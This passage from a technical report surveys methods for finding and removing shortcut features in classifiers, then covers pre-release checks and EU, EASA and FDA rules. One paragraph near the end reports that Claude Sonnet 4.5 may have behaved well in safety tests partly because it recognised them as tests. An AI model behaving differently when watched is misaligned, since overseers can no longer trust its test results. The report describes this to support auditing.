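The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. The reviewers' judgements supplied the information missing from that data. For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy. Switching these off gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5%, but a lower worst-group accuracy of 62.9%.

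SHIFT didn't work with single neurons, because the researchers could make sense of almost none of them and so couldn't decide which to reject. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to reject, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

The people who judged the features had designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the shortcut. The results are good evidence that a team can remove a shortcut it recognises, but little evidence about whether reviewers who don't know what to look for could do the same. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and reviewers would not see a shortcut in that remainder.

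### Larger models and automatic judges

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two larger models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and found that deletion alone worked less well. They also tested their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds the influential features with a regression that predicts the answer from all the features at once, using a penalty that pushes most of their weights to zero. A person still picks out the gender features. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

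| Method | Pythia-70M (%) | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT, deletion only | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, deletion and retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, deletion only | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, deletion and retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |

On the 2-billion-parameter model, SHIFT's deletion step lowered gender accuracy to 51.6%, so the classifier had almost stopped using gender. But its profession accuracy was only 72.8%, because it had not yet learned to rely on the remaining features. Retraining raised this to 94.2%. A team that checks only whether the shortcut is gone could therefore deploy a classifier that predicts profession poorly.

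CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on the largest model, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times leave out the hours a person spends reading features, and CircuitLasso only reduced the number of features to read from 71 to 59. A simpler method, which classifies texts by their similarity to a list of named concepts, reached 86.8% and 91.5% on the two Gemma models. If a team can already name the shortcut and the relevant concepts, it may not need an autoencoder.

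*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to save reading time. Claude rated each feature from 0 to 4 on how closely it related to gender and to profession, based on five texts that activated the feature and five tokens that the feature promoted.

The researchers compared its ratings with their own using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

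κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree 72% of the time. The researchers had already adjusted the instructions after comparing ratings on 60 examples. The model still tended to give a 0 to features related to a concept, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as a match.

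Karvonen and colleagues wanted to grade autoencoders rather than repair a particular classifier. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that deletion achieves:

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the profession classifier on Pythia-70M, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Scores with and without the language model's judgements had a correlation of 0.81, so the judgements made little difference to which autoencoders did well. This is weak evidence for using the language model to approve or reject individual features, because each gender feature it misses stays in the classifier.

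### Turning a rejection into new training data

A concept bottleneck model makes its features easier to review, because it has to predict the answer from a list of concepts that people can inspect. It has two parts:

prediction = h(φ(x))

The first part, φ, gives the input x a score for each concept, such as "hooked beak" or "beach". The second part, h, is usually a weighted sum of these scores. A developer can delete a concept by setting its weight to zero.

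Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that deleting rejected concepts only partly repairs a model. Their method, CBDebug, also uses those concepts to change the training data. In a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, for example, a reviewer might reject "beach" and "lake".

CBDebug first uses the model's own concept scores as labels, recording how strongly each training image shows a beach or a lake. Nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand. It then gives each image a weight, chosen so that the background no longer predicts the type of bird. To find the weights, CBDebug makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the answers, which breaks their link to the background. It trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled pairs of answer and concept scores from the real ones, and calculates:

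uᵢ = η(yᵢ, vᵢ) / (1 − η(yᵢ, vᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the answer for image i, vᵢ contains the image's scores for the rejected concepts, and η is the estimated probability that the pair (yᵢ, vᵢ) came from the shuffled copy. This technique is called permutation weighting.

Suppose there are 1,000 images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with 95% of each on the expected background. Then 475 waterbirds are on water and 25 are on land. Shuffling the answers would leave about 250 of each. For a waterbird on land, η is therefore 250 / (250 + 25) = 0.91, and the weight is 10. For a waterbird on water, η is 250 / (250 + 475) = 0.34, and the weight is 0.53. The 25 rare images now count as much in training as the 475 common ones, since 25 × 10 and 475 × 0.53 are both about 250.

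Giving a few images very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some of the more common images. The lower an image's weight, the more likely CBDebug is to add a rejected concept to it. For example, it might blend a picture of a waterbird on water with a picture of bamboo and keep the label "waterbird". Finally, it retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

Six computer science graduate students reviewed two kinds of concept bottleneck model. PIP-Net uses about 100 to 200 concepts, each shown as patches of training images. Post-hoc CBM uses about 10 to 30, each described in words. The instructions explained what shortcuts are, with wolves and snow as the example, so the reviewers knew to look for them. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the animal correlates with an indoor or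 outdoor setting. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds (%) | PIP-Net, MetaShift (%) | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds (%) | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Deletion | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
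| Weights only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

CBDebug improved the average result in all four cases, but its benefit in any single run is hard to predict. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, results within one standard deviation of the average range from about 36% to 68%. Using the weights alone gave a slightly higher average there, and the variation is too large to tell whether altering the images helped. A team should repeat the repair several times before deciding that it has worked.

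### Why deletion can make a model worse

Deleting the rejected concepts halved Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with so few concepts relies heavily on the shortcut and gives too little weight to the alternatives.

Suppose a model calculates 3 × water + 1 × beak − 2, where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and outputs "waterbird" if the result is positive. A waterbird with the right beak scores 2 on water and −1 on land, so the model classifies it correctly only on water. If a developer deletes the water concept, the bird scores −1 on both backgrounds and is always misclassified. The beak alone could identify the bird under a rule such as 1 × beak − 0.5, but the model has to be retrained to learn that rule.

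Retraining on the original data can bring the shortcut back in another form. After reviewers deleted background concepts from Post-hoc CBM and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, its five most important concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. When CBDebug was used instead, all five concepts for each class described birds, such as "duck-like body" and "orange eyes". Reviewers therefore need to inspect the concepts again after retraining, because the new model may use some that the old one ignored.

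Enouen and Galhotra also tried GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak language model, as the reviewer for Post-hoc CBM. It rejected more concepts on average than people did. On Waterbirds, deletion alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 2.5%, but the full method raised it to 58.3%. On CelebA, where the task was recognising blond hair, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The results suggest that a simple automatic judge can be useful when concepts have plain names and it is told that backgrounds are irrelevant. They don't show how well it would judge an unfamiliar medical feature.

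### A shortcut for butterflies and a core feature for daisies

CBDebug treats a rejected concept as irrelevant to the whole task, which is a problem when a model has many classes. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) had reviewers label the features of a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, the reviewers examined the five features that contributed most to its score, using the images that activated each feature most strongly and heatmaps showing where in each image it activated. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, across 357 classes.

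63.8% of the spurious features were core features for some other class. For example, one feature that responds to flowers is a shortcut for recognising monarch butterflies but a core feature for recognising daisies. Deleting it from the whole network would make the network worse at recognising daisies, so a reviewer has to reject a feature for a particular class.

Wang and colleagues left the features in place and changed the training data instead. They scored how strongly each image showed the spurious features of its class:

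spuriosity of x = average of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ over those features

Here rᵢ(x) is how strongly image x activates feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature's activation in the class. An otter on land gets a low score because the usual water is missing. The researchers then retrained only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 lowest-scoring images from each of the 357 classes.

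Before retraining, the networks were much more accurate on images with the usual cues than on images without them. Retraining narrowed the gap by 10 to 20 percentage points, to less than 5. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary validation images by 1 to 3%. Some loss is expected because these images contain the usual cues. Retraining on 100 random images per class instead didn't close the gap.

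This labelling required a large human study, but teams may be able to reuse such labels. Wang and colleagues measured the gap for each class in 89 models and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Models trained on similar data therefore tend to have similar weaknesses, so a feature that reviewers reject in one model is worth testing in the others.

### Five correction methods compared

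Delzer and Bender compared five methods using about as much data as a hospital might have, far less than the million-plus photographs available to the ImageNet study. In most of their tests, the model had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest groups made up 1% of each set. The datasets included faces with a watermark that correlated with smiling, and tissue samples whose colour revealed which of two hospitals had prepared them.

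The methods work as follows:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** removes the shortcut's concept vector from the activations.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that vector.
- **CFKD** adds counterfactuals to the training data after a teacher has corrected their labels.

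P-ClArC replaces each set of activations a with:

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)]v

Here v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the cue. Every image then has the same amount of the cue, so the later layers can't use it to tell images apart. If v also points partly towards a core feature, P-ClArC removes some of that feature too. RR-ClArC avoids a fixed deletion by adding λ(∇h · v)² to the training loss, where ∇h · v is the sensitivity that TCAV uses and λ sets the penalty's size.

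In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) explain CFKD with the example of a model that uses gender to recognise blond hair. An image generator alters a photograph of a blond woman until the model's answer changes to "not blond". If the altered image shows a blond man, the teacher answers that the hair is still blond, and CFKD adds the image to the training data with that label. This gives the model more examples of blond men, who were rare in the original data.

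The teacher only has to recognise blond hair, and doesn't have to suspect that gender is a shortcut. This avoids much of the difficulty that reviewers have with saliency maps when they haven't been warned about a shortcut. It also makes CFKD the only one of the five that needs no labels for the shortcut.

The table shows Delzer and Bender's results averaged over all nine versions of their datasets. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones. Average group accuracy counts each group equally, however rare it is.

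| Method | Average group accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but it failed on one version of the tissue samples. Its average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR, the weakest method overall, had the best average group accuracy on that dataset, at 81.8%. DFR may do better with more data, since in most of the tests it had only 32 images to learn from, and the model had usually memorised them already.

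The experiment favoured CFKD by using a second model as the teacher, trained on balanced data without the false correlation. A hospital that had such a model could use it directly. A human teacher would have had to judge four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, and would sometimes make mistakes. Delzer and Bender are also among the developers of CFKD, so a comparison by another team would be stronger evidence.

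The other four methods depend on labels showing which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels, they got usable ones for only five of the nine datasets. On images of ovarian follicles, where size was the shortcut, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.

Small validation sets make it hard to tell which version of the repaired model is best. With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the comparison depends heavily on luck. A team with limited time might gain more from collecting extra examples of the rare groups than from trying another correction method.

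### Valid features and the cost of removal

Reviewers may reject a feature that is valid but unfamiliar, such as a new biomarker. They may also disagree about features with familiar names. In the CBDebug study, agreement between two reviewers of the same PIP-Net model averaged 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift, but for the verbal concepts of Post-hoc CBM it was 51.4% and 44.8%. Retraining still helped on average, so the method can work despite some disagreement about which concepts to remove, but that may not help if every reviewer rejects the same useful biomarker.

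Before deciding whether to remove an unfamiliar feature, a team can train one model with it and one without. If the model with the feature does better in several hospitals that supplied no training data, the team has good reason to keep it. Enouen and Galhotra likewise say that an expert may want to keep a concept that looks spurious if it is known to work well in practice.

People sometimes object to a feature for reasons other than accuracy, so testing the model in new hospitals can't settle every case. Marks and colleagues argue that an unintended cue is a problem because nobody meant the model to use it, even if it predicts well. An employer might not want a model to use gender to guess someone's profession, even if doing so improved the guesses in every setting. The team then has to decide how much accuracy it will give up to remove the feature.

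*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when every answer occurs equally often with every value of that feature. Removal can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. The proofs cover linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples, and Khani and Liang found similar effects in experiments on toxic comments and CelebA.

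The problem arises because many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and removing a feature changes which set training produces. Suppose the right answer is always 2a + b, where a and b are core features, and a third feature s always equals a + b. The only training example has a = 1, b = 0 and s = 1, so its answer is 2. A common training procedure finds the smallest weights that fit (the lowest sum of squares). Here those weights are 1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for s.

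For a new case with a = 1, b = 1 and s = 2, this model correctly predicts 3. If a developer removes s and retrains, the weight on a becomes 2 and the weight on b stays at 0, so the model wrongly predicts 2. The feature s did not itself affect the correct answer, but it carried information about b that the training example lacked.

If the right answer were 2a − b, the answer for the new case would be 1. The model with s would still predict 3 and the model without it 2, so removing s would help. Removing the same feature can therefore improve predictions for one group of people and worsen them for another, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

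Khani and Liang propose robust self-training, which removed spurious features in their experiments without lowering overall accuracy. In self-training, one model labels additional examples and a second model learns from those labels. In the first example, the model with s would label the new case 3, and a model without s could then learn the correct weights of 2 and 1. This works only if the first model's labels are good. In the second example, the model with s would label the new case 3 instead of 1, and the second model would learn that mistake even though it never sees s.

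## Where the checks belong in development before deployment

Removing a feature can help one group of people and harm another, so a team has to retest a repaired model before releasing it. The retest needs data that nobody used to find the problem or choose the repair, which the team has to set aside before training starts.

### Before training

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model, so developers first need to describe the intended use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out five steps for doing this, based on guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Developers describe how people will use the system, specify the conditions it will operate in, and work out which of its functions need machine learning. They then specify the range and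 distribution of each input the model has to handle. The last step is to consider which input features the model should receive.

For a tool that detects an illness from gaze, the description might cover patients' ages, the types of eye tracker, the brightness of the screen and whether people wear glasses.

Subject experts then sort the possible cues into acceptable, forbidden and uncertain. For each acceptable cue, they also write down the direction of the effect they expect, such as shorter saccades making a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease more likely. They should do this before training because it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards. For example, a specialist can explain a link between an illness and long fixations by suggesting that patients process information slowly, or a link with short fixations by suggesting that they are restless. Experts can test a feature against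 a prediction written beforehand because that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

The list will never be complete, so the team should treat a feature that isn't on it as uncertain, not forbidden. Otherwise they would reject every new biomarker.

The team also sets the test splits at this stage. All of a person's recordings go into the same split, and at least one whole clinic stays out of training. A colleague outside the development team can keep the final test set where the team can't access it. The team should write down the accuracy it will require, overall and for the worst-performing group, so that it can't lower the requirement after seeing the results.

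Sealing the data matters because a team that tries many repairs will find one that looks good by luck. Suppose 20 repaired models are each right 80% of the time, and the team tests them all on the same 100 recordings. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, but it would still be right only about 80% of the time on new recordings.

### After training

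The team first tests whether the model's output depends on each feature, because a computer can run those tests on thousands of features unattended. People then try to identify the features that affect the output. Finally, experts judge whether each identified feature fits the task, since they can't judge a feature that nobody has identified.

Developers can skip the recognition step for cues on the forbidden list. They already know what these cues are, so they can change each one directly and see whether the output changes. This test is worth running even for cues with low attribution scores, because attribution can be split among correlated features, making a shortcut look unimportant.

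If the experts reject a feature, the team repairs the model and repeats all three tests, since retraining can bring in a new shortcut. The team opens the sealed data only when it has a version it is willing to release. If that version fails and the team changes it in response, the next version needs a new sealed set, because the old one has now influenced the model. If possible, the team should prepare two sealed sets at the start.

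### Who judges what

Developers are best placed to measure how much the model depends on a feature, but they may know little about the disease and usually want to release the model. Subject experts should decide whether a feature fits the task. People who did not help design the model should test whether a feature is recognisable, because the designers often know what they expect to find.

End users, such as the doctors who receive the predictions, can judge whether the output is clear and useful in their work. But they can't easily spot shortcuts, because they see one case at a time. A doctor at one clinic can't tell that the model labels almost everyone recorded on a certain device as a patient. The simulation with 19 intensive-care physicians also gave no evidence that explanations helped them reject unsafe advice. A team shouldn't count on end users to catch what its own reviewers missed.

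EASA makes a similar distinction in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need detailed information about how the model works. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users, who need to understand a particular output in time to act on it.

For development, EASA recommends that the company applying for approval list the people who need explanations, work out what each of them needs, and document the methods it will use. The purposes include finding bias that remains in the trained model and confirming that it has no unintended behaviour, so checks for shortcuts belong at this stage. For operation, the explanation should be clear and help the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. Users need more explanation when the system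 does more. A display that highlights nearby aircraft needs no more explanation than existing equipment, but an assistant that recommends a diversion route has to give reasons.

The developers of a system that estimates air traffic controllers' workload from their gaze need to know whether the score merely follows the number of aircraft on the screen. A controller on duty needs to know whether the current score is reliable, which it may not be if the tracker has lost sight of one eye. An explanation written for the controller would not answer the developers' question.

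EASA's examples of suitable methods for image networks, which it expects to change, include saliency maps and the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. A company could document a saliency map and still miss a shortcut, because in experiments with planted shortcuts, maps could highlight a tag whether or not the model relied on it. The documents should also report what happened when developers changed the suspected cue.

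EASA also points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust. This is a good reason not to grade explanations by how much users trust the system after reading them.

### How many features to review

Reviewers can't read a dictionary of millions of features, so a team has to decide how many to show them. Suppose it draws n features at random, a share s of all features are shortcuts, and reviewers recognise a share r of the shortcuts they see. The probability that they catch at least one is:

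P = 1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ

If 5% of features are shortcuts, the probability that a sample of 60 contains at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. If reviewers recognise only half of the shortcuts they see, the probability of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.975⁶⁰, or 78%. The table also covers cases where shortcuts are rarer.

| Share of features that are shortcuts | Share that reviewers recognise | Chance of catching one in 60 features | Features needed for a 95% chance |
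|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 78% | 119 |
| 1% | All | 45% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 26% | 598 |

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each feature needs about six hours for 119 features and about 30 hours for 598. A second reviewer helps only if the two miss different shortcuts. If each recognises half of the shortcuts and they miss them independently, together they recognise three quarters, and the chance of catching a shortcut that occurs in one in 60 features rises from 78% to 90%. If both miss the same shortcuts, such as faint textures, the chance stays at 78%.

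Catching one shortcut is also much easier than catching them all. A sample of 60 features from the first two rows contains three shortcuts on average, and reviewers who recognise half of them would find one or two. At the same rate, a dictionary of 10,000 features would contain about 500 shortcuts. If the reviewers find none in 60 features, the true share could still be nearly 10%, because they would find none in about one in 20 samples from such a dictionary.

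A random sample of features is therefore useful for estimating how common shortcuts are, but it is a poor way to find the ones that matter. It is better to start with the features that affect the output most, as the researchers did when they reviewed 67 features in the profession classifier. A smaller random sample of the remaining features can then show whether that review missed many shortcuts that matter.

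All of this depends on r, which a team can only know by measuring it. The team can plant a shortcut in a copy of the model and show the copy's features to reviewers who haven't been told about it. If 10 reviewers see the planted feature and five object to it, the estimate of r is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%. With 40 reviewers and 20 objections, the interval is 35% to 65%. A small team could get similar precision by planting several different shortcuts and showing all of them to each reviewer, although one person's answers tend to be similar to each other.

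Planted shortcuts should resemble the ones the team is worried about. Reviewers who spot a large hospital tag may still miss the image texture a scanner produces, so testing them only with tags would overestimate r. The team should also mix in some features it knows are sound and count how many the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted shortcut.

### A release record

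The team should put the results in a short record that someone outside the project can follow. The table shows part of such a record for a hypothetical gaze tool, trained on recordings from two clinics with different eye trackers. The tool combines named metrics with a small network that processes the gaze path. Dependence is the share of test recordings for which the tool's answer changes when the feature is set to a neutral value.

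| Feature | Dependence | Human description | Fit to the task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine timing of fixation durations | 31% | "Shows which tracker made the recording" | Forbidden | Round all durations to 20 milliseconds and retrain |
| Average saccade length | 22% | "Patients' eyes make shorter jumps" | Acceptable, in the expected direction | Keep |
| Pupil size | 9% | "Illness, medication or a brighter screen" | Uncertain | Leave out until the clinics match their screens |
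| Pattern 212 in the network | 6% | Reviewers disagreed | Uncertain | Leave out, then compare versions with and without it in new clinics |
| Share of lost samples | 0% | "Glasses or poor tracking" | Forbidden | No repair needed, but test again after retraining |

The record should also state who made each judgement and why, so that a later team doesn't restore pupil size without knowing why it was removed.

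The final results go below the table. Suppose the repaired tool is right for 158 of 200 people (79%, 95% confidence interval 73% to 84%) at a third clinic, whose recordings were sealed until then. It does worst on healthy people over 70, where it is right for 28 of 40 (70%). The team might then write: "Release the tool for a six-month trial alongside ordinary diagnosis, only with the third clinic's type of tracker. Do not use it for screening." The figures support a trial, but a tool that wrongly flags three in ten healthy people over 70 would cause many needless referrals if a health service used it to screen everyone.

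Large AI developers publish longer records, usually called system cards. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how inspecting internal features can inform a release. Before releasing the model, Anthropic examined whether it behaved well in safety tests partly because it could tell that they were tests. This resembles a shortcut, since the signs of an artificial test may be missing in real use. Researchers found internal features related to fake or suspicious scenarios, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often. Anthropic still released the model, but reported this as a limit on how far its test results could be trusted.

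### When to repeat the checks

A release decision covers one model used in one way, so developers should repeat the checks whenever they retrain the model, whether on new data or the same data. They should also repeat them if the clinic starts to see different patients, such as children, or if doctors change how they diagnose the illness, since that changes what the labels mean.

A new eye tracker is an obvious reason to repeat the checks, but a software update that changes the speed threshold for detecting saccades can matter just as much. So can new screens or lighting.

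Developers may need to repeat the checks when the users change, even if the model and the data stay the same. A specialist might count a patient's age twice by adjusting for it when the score already includes it. A nurse who has only the score can't make that mistake, but may be less likely to notice an absurd result.

Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody reported. EASA's concept paper recommends that a system check whether its inputs stay within the expected range and distribution, and record enough data for people to reconstruct what went wrong. A range check alone would miss many device changes, because a fixation of 240 milliseconds is normal on any tracker. The team should store the device model and software version with every recording, and compare distributions as well as single values.

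EASA's proposed rules don't allow a model to learn during operation, as the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers have to train updates offline and introduce them through a documented process. The team can then repeat the checks with each update, instead of constantly rechecking a model that changes during use.

### What is binding in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duties on these points, but most of them don't apply yet. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk will have to examine their data for harmful biases and take steps to correct them. The data must suit the setting where people will use the system, and the system's overseers must be able to interpret its output. A model that misdiagnoses patients because it recognises their clinic's equipment would plausibly violate these requirements. The Act doesn't prescribe particular tests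 such as ablation.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date covers medical devices, as the law firm COBALT notes, so it would probably apply to a diagnostic gaze tool. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it will come under the requirements only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

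These dates could change again for medical products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. The existing medical device rules still require manufacturers to show that their products are safe and perform as intended.

Developers who want to prepare early have few official standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that would let developers presume they comply, and it covers quality management. A change that already applies lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. A team may need such data to find out whether its model works worse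 for a particular ethnic group.

Aviation follows a separate route. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. A company building a cockpit system will then have to follow those aviation rules.

Those rules are still proposals. EASA published the first set in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific areas of aviation. The 2024 concept paper remains advice, though EASA can refer to it when assessing individual projects. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the paper's next version, which adds advanced automation and further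 AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August.

The European aviation regulator EASA (2026) argued that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. It said, for example, that a software tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same principle could help a team decide how many features to review. A gaze tool that only suggests which recordings a specialist should read first needs less scrutiny than one that decides who gets a brain scan, provided that the specialist still reads every recording.

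In the United States, manufacturers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of diagnostic software, but the agency's guidance on getting it is not binding. Its main document on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft from January 2025 that includes advice on testing usability and an example of a model card, a short public summary of a model. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists transparency, bias, data quality and human factors among the main concerns in the draft. The FDA has since put the final version on its list of planned guidance.

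A second FDA document covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in advance. The agency issued the final version in August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Once the FDA has accepted a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. A sensible plan for the gaze tool would require the team to repeat the shortcut checks before each update and specify which results should stop the update.

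FUTURE-AI is a voluntary guideline on AI in healthcare, published in 2025 by an international group of experts. It recommends that developers work out with end users whether those users need explanations, then test with them whether the explanations are correct and useful. This fits the operational side of EASA's distinction. Developers still have to look for shortcuts themselves before any end user sees the tool.
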